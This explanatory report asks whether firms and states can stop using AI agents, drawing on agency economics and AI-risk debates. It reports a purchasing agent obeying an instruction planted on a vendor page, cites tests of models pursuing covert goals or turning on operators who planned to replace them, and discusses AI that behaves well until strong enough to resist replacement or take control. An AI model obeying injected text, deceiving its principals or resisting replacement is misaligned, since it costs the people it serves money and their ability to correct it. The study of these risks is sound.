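# Why owners and states may be unable to stop using AI agents, and how much agency loss they would then accept

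## What an exit option is and how it limits agency loss

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with some independence. It looks things up, chooses and acts, and the people who use it may see only the result. Firms and governments now give such systems work that employees used to do. Anyone who delegates work risks having it done not quite as they wanted, and people have long protected themselves against that risk by keeping the power to end the arrangement. An owner can dismiss a manager, and a ministry can cancel a contract and do the job itself. It is less clear whether this protection works against AI agents, because a firm that wants to stop using them may find that its rivals still use them, that nobody on its staff remembers how to do the work, and that it has spent its money on systems that are of little use without AI.

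*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a mid-sized manufacturer whose AI agent compares quotes and reorders consumables when stock runs low, spending up to 50,000 rupees an order. The agent retrieves a vendor's catalogue page that contains an instruction to treat a rival vendor's quotes as unavailable. It complies and pays twenty per cent above the market price forty times before the monthly review.

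A sensible owner would not give up on AI purchasing over forty bad orders. The firm would block the page and review orders every week. Suppose instead that the agents overpay by a few per cent on everything, for reasons nobody can fully explain, and each repair recovers only part of the money. The owners could probably bear a loss of 3 per cent if the agents cost far less than the buyers they replaced, but probably not 30 per cent. The loss at which they would stop using the agents depends on what they would do instead and how much it would cost to switch.

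Such a case is plausible, since Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI at scale to negotiate binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). An agent can also buy badly without encountering a hostile web page. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen AI models identical shopping requests on behalf of invented consumers, some wealthy and some poor. When asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to the wealthy users and $128 to the poor ones. Setting a numerical price limit nearly closed the gap in most of the capable models, so owners have remedies to try before they consider giving up an agent.

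### What delegation costs

The terms used here come from economics. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages an agent to perform some service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. They focused on shareholders and managers but stressed that the problem is general and also occurs in government bureaus. In this report, the principal is mainly a firm's owners or a state, and the agent is mainly an AI system. This stretches the definition a little, because people don't sign contracts with software.

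Jensen and Meckling divided the costs of such a relationship into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent. They include budget limits and operating rules, so the manufacturer's 50,000-rupee ceiling counts as monitoring, as does its monthly review. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour. A software agent has no money to spend, and Darapaneni and colleagues treat constraints built into the system as the equivalent, which the buyer presumably pays for. Residual loss is whatever divergence remains despite monitoring and bonding, which in this case is the overpayment that still gets through.

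In this report, agency loss is the gap between what the principal would get from a perfectly faithful agent and what the principal actually gets, including the cost of monitoring. Some papers define it more narrowly. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the term only for the distance between the intended outcome and the system's behaviour. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts a failure as agency loss, rather than plain error, only if the conditions of delegation contributed to it. The broad definition is more useful for deciding whether to stop using an agent because it includes monitoring costs. A manufacturer that hires thirty auditors to catch every bad order has almost no residual loss, but may still be worse off than it was with human buyers.

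Jensen and Meckling assumed that the principal and the agent each pursue their own ends. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that an AI agent has no interests but that agency loss occurs anyway, because the principal cannot write down everything that matters, cannot see all the information the agent acts on, and sees outcomes but not the reasoning behind them. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an enormous layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that most present agents arguably have no hidden agenda but may still misbehave. Rauba and colleagues are more concerned, and cite tests in which language models pursued covert goals. Much of this dispute does not matter to the owners of the overpaying manufacturer,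 who lose the same five per cent whatever the cause.

The dispute bears more directly on agency rent, which is what an agent gains beyond the minimum needed to get the work done, because the principal cannot see or control everything. A human purchasing agent who accepts gifts from suppliers collects a rent. Rent differs from agency loss because a principal can lose without anyone gaining, as with the traveller's layover. With AI, the rent may go to someone other than the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers an agent sent to buy a phonograph for under $500, where the platform company that deploys the agent has instructed it to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. The agent is disloyal to the buyer, and the platform company benefits.

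### How the power to leave limits the loss

Suppose the manufacturer's owners have tried rules and reviews and are still losing money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) lists the textbook remedies in order: monitoring, incentives and, as a last resort, dismissal. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that incentives don't work if the agent has no use for pay. The owners would then have to rely more on dismissal.

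The value of being able to dismiss the agent depends on the principal's outside option, or fallback, which is the best thing the principal can do if the present arrangement ends. For the manufacturer, this might be a human buying office. Switching to the fallback incurs a one-time exit cost for rehiring, retraining, rebuilding systems and any sales lost meanwhile. The tolerated loss is the largest agency loss at which the principal still prefers staying to leaving. It rises as the fallback gets worse or the exit cost gets higher. Owners with no workable fallback will therefore tolerate a large loss, and this may be rational even if they are unhappy with the arrangement.

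Exit can limit the loss in two ways. First, the principal can leave when things get bad enough, which caps the loss whether or not the agent knows or cares. Second, the threat of exit can deter the agent. A human buyer who expects to be dismissed for taking gifts, for example, may not take them. Deterrence is the less reliable of the two with AI. It can work on the supplier, who wants to keep the customer. But it may have no effect on the agent itself, or may make it behave worse, since Rauba and colleagues also cite simulated tests in which models that learned they were about to be replaced turned against the people they were working for.

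Owners may lose more than the ceiling for two reasons. First, they cannot leave over a loss they have not noticed, and the manufacturer's agent placed forty orders before anyone looked. Second, managers usually make the decision for them, and managers are agents too. A manager who staked a career on the AI purchasing system may tolerate a larger loss than the owners would, because the money lost belongs to the owners.

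Standard theories of delegation assume that the principal can act once the loss is plain. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) surveys these theories and describes their shared premise that delegation is imperfect, but the organisation ultimately sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them. It also restates an old distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. Owners may keep the formal right to dismiss their AI agents long after they have lost the practical ability to use it.

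### Four kinds of exit

People who say that a firm "can always stop" may have any of four things in mind.

They may mean returning the work to people. The manufacturer rehires buyers, or moves former buyers back to their old jobs, and switches the agents off. What follows is mainly about this exit because it is the only one that ends the dependence on AI while the work continues.

They may mean changing AI supplier, so that the manufacturer keeps automated purchasing but gets it from someone else. This works well against a supplier that skims, but poorly against a fault that all suppliers' agents share. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) ran a thousand trials in each of several product categories and found that the products' market shares depended on which model did the buying. A new supplier may well change what the manufacturer buys, then, but not necessarily for the better.

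A third option is to go back to an older model from the same supplier. This removes a fault that an upgrade introduced, but it also loses whatever the upgrade improved, and it only works if the supplier still offers the old version.

Finally, a principal can give up the activity. The manufacturer can close the product line or sell the factory. Owners of firms nearly always have this exit, though it may be ruinous. States often lack it. A government can hardly stop collecting taxes or defending its borders just because its agents do these things badly.

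The other exits matter because they may be able to replace human staff as a fallback. If the manufacturer can switch to an honest supplier within a week, having no human buyers left hardly affects the size of its loss. But the lack of human buyers matters a lot if every supplier's agents overpay in the same way.

Narrowing the agents' authority, say by requiring human approval for large orders, is an attempt to fix the arrangement without leaving it. The economist Albert Hirschman called this voice, and it is not an exit in any of these senses.

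### Three things said to remove the exit

People who doubt that principals can go back to human work usually cite competitive pressure, reduced human capacity and sunk investment, often together, but each weakens the exit option in a different way.

Competition can lower the value of a fallback even when the fallback still works. Suppose the manufacturer has kept its buying office in full working order, and the buyers could take over immediately. But AI purchasing has let its rivals cut their prices, and at those prices a firm with a human buying office loses money.

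Even if a firm had no rivals and its customers would pay enough to cover a human buying office, it might no longer have anyone who could run one. Much of a buyer's skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and don't fully write down. In *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026), Gartner, a research and advisory firm, advises purchasing chiefs to record what their experienced buyers know before they scale up AI agents: which trade-offs are acceptable, how to handle exceptions, and when to escalate. This advice makes sense only if much of that knowledge is still unwritten. A firm that ignores it may lose the knowledge when its staff leave, and then be unable to return to human buying even when doing so would be worthwhile.

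Up to a point, faded capacity is another exit cost, because rehiring and retraining cost money. But a firm can pay to restore a skill only while someone can still practise or teach it. If AI does all the work in a trade, the firm may find nobody to hire at any price, or may have to wait years while people learn.

Sunk investment is spending that the principal cannot recover by changing course, and it needs more care than it usually gets. Money already spent is gone whether the firm stays or leaves, so by itself it is no reason to stay. What changes is the comparison from here on. The manufacturer has already paid to rebuild its ordering systems around AI, so staying costs only the running expenses, while going back means paying afresh for systems that people can use. Sunk investment in this sense raises the price of the move. (Managers may also cling to a bad investment because they hate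 to write it off. That is a common mistake, and an owner can overrule it.)

Competitive pressure and lost skills respond differently when conditions improve. If all the manufacturer's rivals gave up AI purchasing tomorrow, the competitive pressure would lift almost at once, but the firm would still lack the buyers it had lost. Engineers and economists call this hysteresis, the failure of a system to return to its earlier state after the cause of a change has gone. The two problems also need different remedies. An industry-wide agreement would relieve competitive pressure without restoring lost skills, while a firm that kept a few buyers in practice would preserve skills but remain exposed to cheaper rivals. One problem can also worsen the other, since a firm under price pressure will consider cutting the buyers it keeps only in reserve.

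### Where the two views part

One view is that owners and states can always stop using AI agents, so agency loss cannot for long exceed what they would lose by going back to working without agents. The opposing view is that competition, reinforced by lost skills and money already spent, takes that choice away, so agency loss can grow far past the point at which owners and states would once have stopped.

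The economist Robin Hanson is close to the first view. In his blog post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019), he found it plausible that agents' rents would grow along with principals' gains as AI becomes more capable, but he knew of nothing in the academic literature on agency to suggest that people would end up worse off overall. The power to leave is an obvious reason to expect that they would not, since principals could drop agents if they did worse with them than without them. Hanson was answering *What failure looks like* (2019), in which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of human control through widespread automation. Christiano later gave the opposing view on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that once people have delegated to an enormous workforce of AI systems, "you don't have any other options."

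The disagreement turns on questions that are easier to investigate than the views themselves:

- Can one firm return to the old method while its rivals do not?
- How quickly do people lose a skill when AI does the work, and can an organisation recover know-how it has lost?
- When firms that reorganised around AI wanted people back, did they get them?
- Can a government still judge the work it buys once it can no longer do that work?
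- Will another AI supplier, or an older model, serve in place of human staff?
- Could armed forces and cyber defenders fight without AI against opponents who use it?
- Can a whole sector step back together if no member can afford to do so alone?
- Where leaving is impossible, how much can complaint and correction achieve?

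## The view that owners and states can always stop using AI agents

People who are optimistic about delegating to AI can accept that agents will overcharge, cut corners and hide things. They can still expect owners and states to benefit overall, because people who do badly out of an arrangement usually change it. Robin Hanson has argued for this kind of optimism, though his argument relies less on a return to human staff than one might expect.

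### Hanson's argument from scale

In his 2019 Overcoming Bias post, Hanson expects rents and gains to grow together because he guesses that when people do twice as much of something and get about twice the value from it, they also lose about twice as much through imperfect agents, and the agents collect about twice the rent. Suppose a firm's purchasing would be worth 100 a year with perfectly faithful agents, and the firm loses 10 of that because its agents are imperfect. If better agents raise the 100 to 200 and the loss rises to 20, the owners keep 180 instead of 90. They would be worse off than before only if the loss passed 110, more than half of the 200.

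Hanson also uses economic theory to address the fear that AI agents may become much cleverer than the people they work for. Economists who model delegation usually assume a perfectly rational agent, which amounts to an infinitely clever one, and their models typically yield limited and modest rents. Hanson says economists have found that delegation is harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are a noisy guide to effort, when each agent is more nearly unique, and when agents can easily coordinate with one another, but not that it is harder when agents are more intelligent. AI reduces some of these difficulties and may increase others. A firm can replace one copy of a program with another in minutes, but copies of the same program may also find it easy to coordinate.

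Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child is worse off with a more capable agent, or with a more capable pool to choose from, and suspects the child is better off.

The example is a good one, but it does not show that a principal can go back to doing without agents. A twelve-year-old ruler cannot dismiss all the regents and run the treasury alone. For protection, the child relies on having a choice of agents, and on courts and guards who will enforce a dismissal. Without these, a clever agent is less welcome. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle, the Lord Protector, took the throne.

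Hanson concludes that the burden of argument lies on those who think AI will be radically different from the relationships economists have studied. This claim is harder to dismiss than the claim that the literature proves AI agents safe, because it is more modest.

*AI risk again* (Hanson, 2023) argues that the leaders of today's organisations already take rents at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers, and that competition between organisations keeps those rents tolerable. Hanson thinks people could tolerate such rents even if AI doubled or quadrupled them. He does not derive this rough figure, but the arithmetic above shows why it might not alarm him. If the firm's loss rose from 10 per cent to 40 per cent while the value of the work doubled, its owners would keep 120, which is more than the 90 they keep now. Hanson accepts that some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup,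 but says each would be a small part of the economy.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson expects many organisations to supply many AIs. When an AI misbehaves, its maker and its customers suffer most of the harm, so both have good reason to test and monitor it. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more, he would consider extending liability law. He accepts that an AI may serve its own interests more freely when its owners cannot easily follow its work. He denies only that the literature supports the further claim that rents grow with the gap in intelligence.

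He also concludes that it is too early to learn much about controlling future AI systems, and that it is better to work on the problem once concrete cases appear. This argument depends heavily on being able to reverse course. Waiting does little harm if firms can repair or abandon their agents after they see what goes wrong, but it could do a great deal of harm if the people who used to do the work have gone by then.

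### What Carlier and Davidson accept and reject

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020) examined the economics literature Hanson relied on and consulted several economists. They agree with Hanson that the models typically produce modest rents. They also agree that the size of the rents matters, because AI systems would get rich through rents, and a system that earned little or nothing would probably have little influence over the future.

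Carlier and Davidson reject Hanson's use of the literature on delegation against Christiano's scenario of a gradual loss of human control. Christiano told them that the scenario requires only ordinary rents, and that the main harm would come later, from what AI systems did with the influence they had gained. Models of delegation estimate what an agent can extract, but do not cover what it does afterwards. Carlier and Davidson add that Hanson's reading was reasonable, given how Christiano had first described the scenario.

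Carlier and Davidson's more damaging complaint is that the models generally pair a fully rational agent with a principal who is at least as rational. After an extensive search, which included asking contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational party. So economists may not have found that clever agents take advantage of slower principals, but they have hardly studied the question. Little of the large literature Hanson cites covers the case where AI is most likely to differ, and it is hard to see how it can place much burden of proof on anyone there.

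The models are also brittle. Small changes in their assumptions can change the result, so Carlier and Davidson don't expect a general answer to how large AI rents will be. But they note that rents tend to be higher when the task is more complex and harder to monitor, so rents would rise if owners gave AI agents more complicated work.

Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that a model without this assumption would be easy to write. For example, a principal might reward an agent for reducing carbon dioxide without realising that one way of doing so would kill everyone. Garrett suggested that economists pay such cases little attention because the conclusion is so obvious, and warned against inferring from the literature that such cases cannot happen.

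A principal who knows everything an agent might do, and who is free not to hire it, will never accept a deal that looks worse than not hiring. The usual models assume that the principal can walk away. They may show how small the agency losses are under that assumption, but they cannot show that the principal will remain able to walk away.

### "People will promptly realise"

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had raised a different objection to Hanson. He argued that economists' models assume someone can enforce contracts, and that institutions may not be able to enforce them against advanced AI. "Contract" is partly a figure of speech here because, as one reader of the review pointed out, people will probably delegate to AI by setting its motivations rather than by drafting legal documents. In practice, a firm with AI purchasing agents needs to know whether they will follow its rules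 and whether it can do anything about it when they don't.

Carlier and Davidson grant that enforcement may fail if people and their institutions are too weak to punish an AI. They expect it to work when AIs are about as smart as people, or when powerful AIs do the enforcing. They add an argument from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that if people cannot enforce contracts with AIs, they "will promptly realise and stop using AIs". On this argument, we should expect contracts with AIs to be enforceable wherever AIs remain in use.

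This one sentence is the most direct statement of the view that principals can always stop using AI agents. The argument is that bad arrangements end, so the ones that survive must be tolerable. It is appealing because it doesn't depend on a theory of how AI agents behave.

Continued use shows only that the losses from AI agents are tolerable compared with the alternative. Suppose faithful agents would earn a firm 10 million a year. Its actual agents ignore some of their instructions, nobody can make them comply, and the firm earns 6 million. Going back to human staff would earn it 2 million after the cost of the move. The owners realise all this promptly, as proponents of the view expect, and keep the agents. They would have stopped if human staff could have earned them 7 million. Their decision to keep the agents shows that they expect to lose less than 8 million, the difference between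 faithful agents and human staff. Inferring that they can also enforce their instructions requires assuming that they have something nearly as good to go back to, which is the point in dispute.

A commenter on the review made a related complaint, that the step was plausible but debatable and seemed to assume part of what such discussions are about. The commenter argued that people can realise and stop only if they get a chance to learn from their mistakes. They might not get one if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, or if an AI behaved well until it was strong enough not to need to. People might also know that they cannot enforce their contracts and carry on anyway, because the losses are small beside the benefits. The commenter thought this could still end badly, through rare events that nobody had planned for, competition, or harm to others, such as future generations. But the commenter allowed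 that people's ability to notice and react is some reason to expect enforceable contracts.

Carlier and Davidson raise a similar worry in a footnote. They imagine a principal who knows that an agent might do something catastrophic, but not what. Under competitive pressure, "maybe in a time of war", delegating could still be the principal's best option, even though it leaves humanity as a whole worse off. They suspect that economic models would confirm that principals take this risk when competition is fierce enough. They set the case aside because they think it belongs more to the study of harms to third parties than to the theory of delegation.

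The footnote is hard to reconcile with the sentence about stopping. In the footnote, the principal has realised the danger and still does not stop. No one is forcing it to continue. It continues because delegating has the better expected outcome for it. If people stop using AIs only when stopping benefits them, a promise that they will stop gives no reassurance about the cases where it doesn't.

### Competition among the agents themselves

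Even a firm that cannot go back to human staff has some protection if several agents compete for its business. Carlier and Davidson think AI may help here, because anyone with the software can copy and run an AI, whereas each person has to be taught a skill. According to an economics paper they quote on the rise of agency rents, a principal who could auction the job among otherwise identical agents could pick the one with the smallest incentive problem, and so pay the smallest rent.

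Wei Dai, commenting on the review, suggested that competition among agents might eliminate their rents entirely. If agents expect to profit from shirking, they should bid against each other and accept lower pay until the profit is gone. Dai also pointed to a textbook model in which the agent's interests diverge from the principal's and the principal cannot see everything, yet the agent earns no rent because the principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The authors partly agreed, and changed their claim that agents will get some rents to say that AI agents could get some. But they held that eliminating rents altogether would take something close to perfect competition, which almost never exists in practice.

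Dai also wondered whether rents that depend on a lack of competition are just monopoly rents. The authors replied that the two have different sources. A monopoly rent goes to a firm with few or no competitors, such as the only firm with the right to use a patented technology. An agency rent comes from delegation, as when someone who chooses a firm's investments picks those that pay the highest commission. If the firm could see this happening, it could write a contract that punished the behavior. The two rents are easy to confuse because weak competition increases both.

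Competition between suppliers of AI agents could reduce the manufacturer's loss from its purchasing agent, but not eliminate it. Suppose the agent's supplier collects 80,000 rupees a month in commissions by steering orders to expensive vendors, and this costs the manufacturer 120,000. Rival suppliers who expect the same commissions should be willing to cut their fees by up to 80,000 to win the contract. If they cut the full amount, the manufacturer would recover two-thirds of its loss without rehiring human buyers. It would still lose the other 40,000, because the steering costs it more than the supplier gains.

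This protection requires several suppliers. If only one were left, its customers could limit what it charged only if they could do without it, so their ability to fall back on human workers would matter again.

### How fast organisations change

Owners who have a fallback today also need time to notice that they are losing it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives some reason to think owners will have that time. The essay announces the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, whose founders regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities will. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless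 someone finds a faster way to run them.

Two of the founders, Narayanan and Kapoor, had set out the idea earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that the large economic effects of AI will take decades, because firms have to turn new methods into products and then work out how to use them. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They call this the median outcome and say they cannot be certain of it.

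Neither essay's thesis is that firms can always go back to human staff. Kapoor and colleagues say that slowing the pace of change can buy time to shape a technology's effects, but they criticise people who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself. One can infer from their position, though they do not claim it, that slow change would give owners time to keep a fallback working. For example, a firm that hands its purchasing to agents one category at a time can watch the results and keep some of its human buyers until it is satisfied.

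Although the inference is reasonable, slow adoption gives owners an opportunity but no particular reason to take it. A firm may spend ten years adopting AI and still let its last experienced buyer retire in the ninth year. Adoption may also be slow on average across the economy, while a single office might switch over in a month. Slow organisations will presumably also take a long time to reverse the change. A firm that needs five years to rebuild its work around AI may need about as long to rebuild it around people, and it has to bear the losses the agents cause in the meantime.

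## The view that competition takes the choice away

A firm's owners might know exactly how much they lose by using AI agents, have years to prepare, and still keep the agents because their rivals do. Several AI researchers have had similar worries, mostly about humanity as a whole rather than shareholders, but much of their reasoning also applies to a single firm or government.

### Christiano's point of no recovery

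In the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, machine learning makes organisations very good at pursuing whatever they can measure, such as higher profits or lower reported crime. For a while, people notice when the results differ from what they wanted, and they improve the measures. Eventually this work becomes too complex for human reasoning, so machines take it over too. Christiano expects real disagreement about whether anything is wrong, because people will be getting richer. Some states may slow their use of machine learning, but he expects them to "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". He doesn't estimate how far behind they would fall.

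In the second part, some AI systems seek influence and behave well as long as that gains them more. Automation spreads until people could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Christiano thinks such a failure would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail under the shock, and their failure puts other systems in conditions they weren't trained for, so they fail too. He finds it hard to see how people could withstand this without a large, deliberate effort to depend less on machines, and that effort might be very expensive.

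Rivals matter much less here. A country with no enemies or competitors would be just as helpless if AI ran its power grid and no person knew how to run it. People may also lack the evidence to justify the expense of preparing. Christiano points out that if they deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. This is a problem for Hanson's advice to wait for concrete cases, since a firm that promptly corrects every bad order gets little warning before all its systems fail at once.

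On AXRP, Christiano added that a vast AI workforce could also stop people from taking the work back, and that almost everyone "doing anything in the world" by then, AI workers included, would oppose the attempt. This claim is stronger than the claim that people have no fallback, because it requires AI systems that resist replacement. Without a fallback, the manufacturer could be unable to give up its purchasing agents even if they did not resist being switched off.

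### Critch's production web

Competition plays a larger part in a story that the AI researcher Andrew Critch told in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* in 2021. Technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can manage their staff directly. Firms that don't use it heavily begin to fall behind, so nearly all firms adopt it. The most automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster than firms that wait for people. Within a few years, they have replaced almost all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

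These firms sell people an abundance of goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to object to them. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts are little help because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. In one version, countries with strict rules either loosen them or decline in importance. Some people then ask their governments to return to human-centred production, but governments find no way to do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In the end the firms use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

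Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up instead of falling behind. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce drives every version. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to hold one person back. If he is right, one careful board can achieve very little by declining to use AI agents.

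Critch's story illustrates how competition could remove the choice, but it isn't evidence that it will. He assumes that firms with less automation fall behind. He also mentions research suggesting that competition works differently in different industries, and that companies have sometimes raced towards higher safety standards. The boards in his story are also slow to want a way out, and until they recognise the harm, competition can't be said to have prevented them from acting on it.

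### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the argument most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people. In the United States, workers earn about 60 per cent of national income, and consumers, who are mostly the same people, account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but much of their leverage comes from being hard to replace. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, they lose that leverage.

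Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons why firms would adopt AI even so. The first is competition. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply, so a company that insists on strict human oversight might become uncompetitive. AI also scales more easily than human labour. A firm that needs a thousand more buyers must recruit and train them, while a firm using agents can copy the software for the price of the computing power, and the copies don't need rest. Investors will prefer the firm that can grow this way.

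The other two reasons have more to do with the fallback. Employers of people must pay minimum wages, social contributions and payroll taxes, and the authors saw few equivalent burdens on AI when they wrote. Part of the disadvantage of human staff therefore comes from law, which governments could change. Finally, firms and workers may stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which the authors call anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects purchasing to be automated soon trains for something else, and the manufacturer, expecting the same, cancels its apprenticeships. The supply of buyers could then shrink before the agents work well, leaving even a firm that never adopted them short of staff.

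States face similar pressures. A government that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind one that gives AI more power. AI administrators can work around the clock, and if the government controls them, they don't take bribes or build power bases of their own. In culture, the disadvantage of avoiding AI grows as more people use it. Kulveit and colleagues imagine parts of cultural life that people can enter only through AI, much as they need lawyers to deal with the courts.

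The authors think that using one of these systems to restrain another could backfire, for example when a government tries to protect workers from firms. Suppose a state taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job. Citizens then depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on their taxes, so they have less power to make it keep paying. Meanwhile, companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the public comes to see handing decisions to AI as good, people may stop counting it as a loss, and will presumably accept more of it.

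For similar reasons, the authors expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Requiring human oversight reduces the value of automation, and the larger the reduction, the more firms gain by evading the rule. Countries that adopt such rules alone may end up weaker than countries that don't. But the authors don't think the outcome is inevitable, and say that people can still intervene.

Partial automation might be enough to start the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) considers teams of people and AI whose work reflects human values less well than the work of people alone. If these teams are more efficient, they could outcompete people working alone, and economically important work could drift away from what people value. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also warns of a dependence on AI that reinforces itself until people can no longer end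 it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* often describes losses to citizens, workers and consumers, who can no longer make firms and states serve them. Each AI system may do just what its firm asks, and the owners may lose nothing. To apply the argument to owners with unfaithful agents, one must also assume that the agents make the owners worse off and that the owners would stop using them if not for competition.

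### The argument in five steps

None of these authors sets out the argument about exit in quite this form, but it can be put together from what they say:

1. Firms and states that rely on AI outperform those that rely on people. The authors argue for this, citing speed, low cost and ease of copying. They assume that the advantage will be large, and that it will remain after subtracting whatever the agents waste or take.
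2. A principal that stays out, or goes back alone, loses its market or its security. This is mostly an assumption. Christiano and Critch assert it, and Kulveit and colleagues infer it from the expected advantages of AI without measuring how harshly competition would punish a firm that abstained.
3. People lose the ability to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this from the incentives to stop training, though they do not measure how fast skills fade.
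4. Going back comes to cost more than the agents' faults do. This is an assumption. It compares two amounts, and none of these authors estimates either.
5. Principals therefore accept losses over which they would once have left. This follows from the fourth step if principals weigh the costs sensibly.

The first two steps can explain only a limited agency loss, because an unfaithful agent also harms the rivals who use it. Suppose that buying a part through human staff costs 100 rupees, that faithful agents would cut this to 80, and that real agents overpay by 15. Firms with agents then pay 95, and a firm with human buyers can't match them. If the agents overpaid by 25, their users would pay 105, and the firm with human buyers would undercut them. So while some firm still has a working human office, competition alone cannot make the whole industry accept an overpayment of more than 20 rupees.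 The argument extends to larger overpayments only if firms have lost the skills to buy without agents, or if returning to human staff would be expensive.

This ceiling applies only to losses that make a firm less competitive. If the agents harm outsiders, or do damage that appears only after many years, a firm that tolerates the harm may outcompete one that doesn't. The argument from competition is therefore stronger for the dangers to humanity that worry Christiano, Critch and Kulveit than for ordinary overcharging.

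The fourth step also needs more support than evidence that people rely heavily on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to either condition.

### Replies and answers

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is the most detailed direct reply, though he describes it as very rough notes. Davidson, who co-wrote the review of the economics literature with Carlier, accepts that people may stop earning wages but asks why they would stop owning things. An owner can compete by letting AI make as much money as possible without any oversight, and still keep the money. He expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a few people, which he considers a serious danger, but a different one from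 all humans losing power.

Kulveit answered that people can have little say over income collected in their name. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides what people pay or how to spend the money. Another commenter objected that kings lost their powers through rebellion and beheading, so the example better fits a violent takeover by AI. The commenter is right about the history, but the example still shows that a title can long outlast the control that came with it.

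Davidson also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost control themselves. They deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and if AI is faithful, it can warn them of the danger. One of the paper's authors replied that these leaders might knowingly accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the rest to do the same. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is clearly correct. Davidson himself suggested that each country might want its own AI to inspect the other's before trusting any agreement, but that neither would let in a foreign AI it had not inspected.

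Another objection is that moderately unfaithful agents may not stay that way. Davidson expects people to have millions of AIs work on making AI more faithful while the gradual loss of control is supposed to be happening. The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar argument in 2019, in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He thought that people with fairly faithful AI would use it to build better AI and largely reverse the damage, but that people who could no longer reverse it would go on to lose nearly everything.

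The author who had described the hundred-year bargain expected safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competition would keep people from using safe AI even after they had found a way to build it. This seems the best answer in the exchange. The pressure that stops the manufacturer from rehiring people would also stop it from buying a more honest but slower agent. But the argument depends on how much worse safe AI would perform, and the author gives no evidence that the gap would be large.

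Davidson came to agree more with the paper. He thought its argument was better understood as "competitive pressure to hand off to misaligned AI", and said he accepted it in that form. He was still puzzled about why people could never coordinate to take back control if the AIs were not seeking power. He guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though AI is technically faithful are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by unfaithful AI.

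Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people who lose their jobs and their say in public life would organise, as the Luddites did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood's writers did when they bargained over AI in 2023. He also doubts that AI will spread uniformly, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate it so differently.

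The Luddites are weak evidence that people can reverse automation, because the looms stayed in use. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, and he lists sunk costs and organisational routine among the forces that make technologies hard to abandon. He also imagines a political bloc of workers and firms that depend on AI for their income and defend it. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that states could use AI to predict and suppress unrest.

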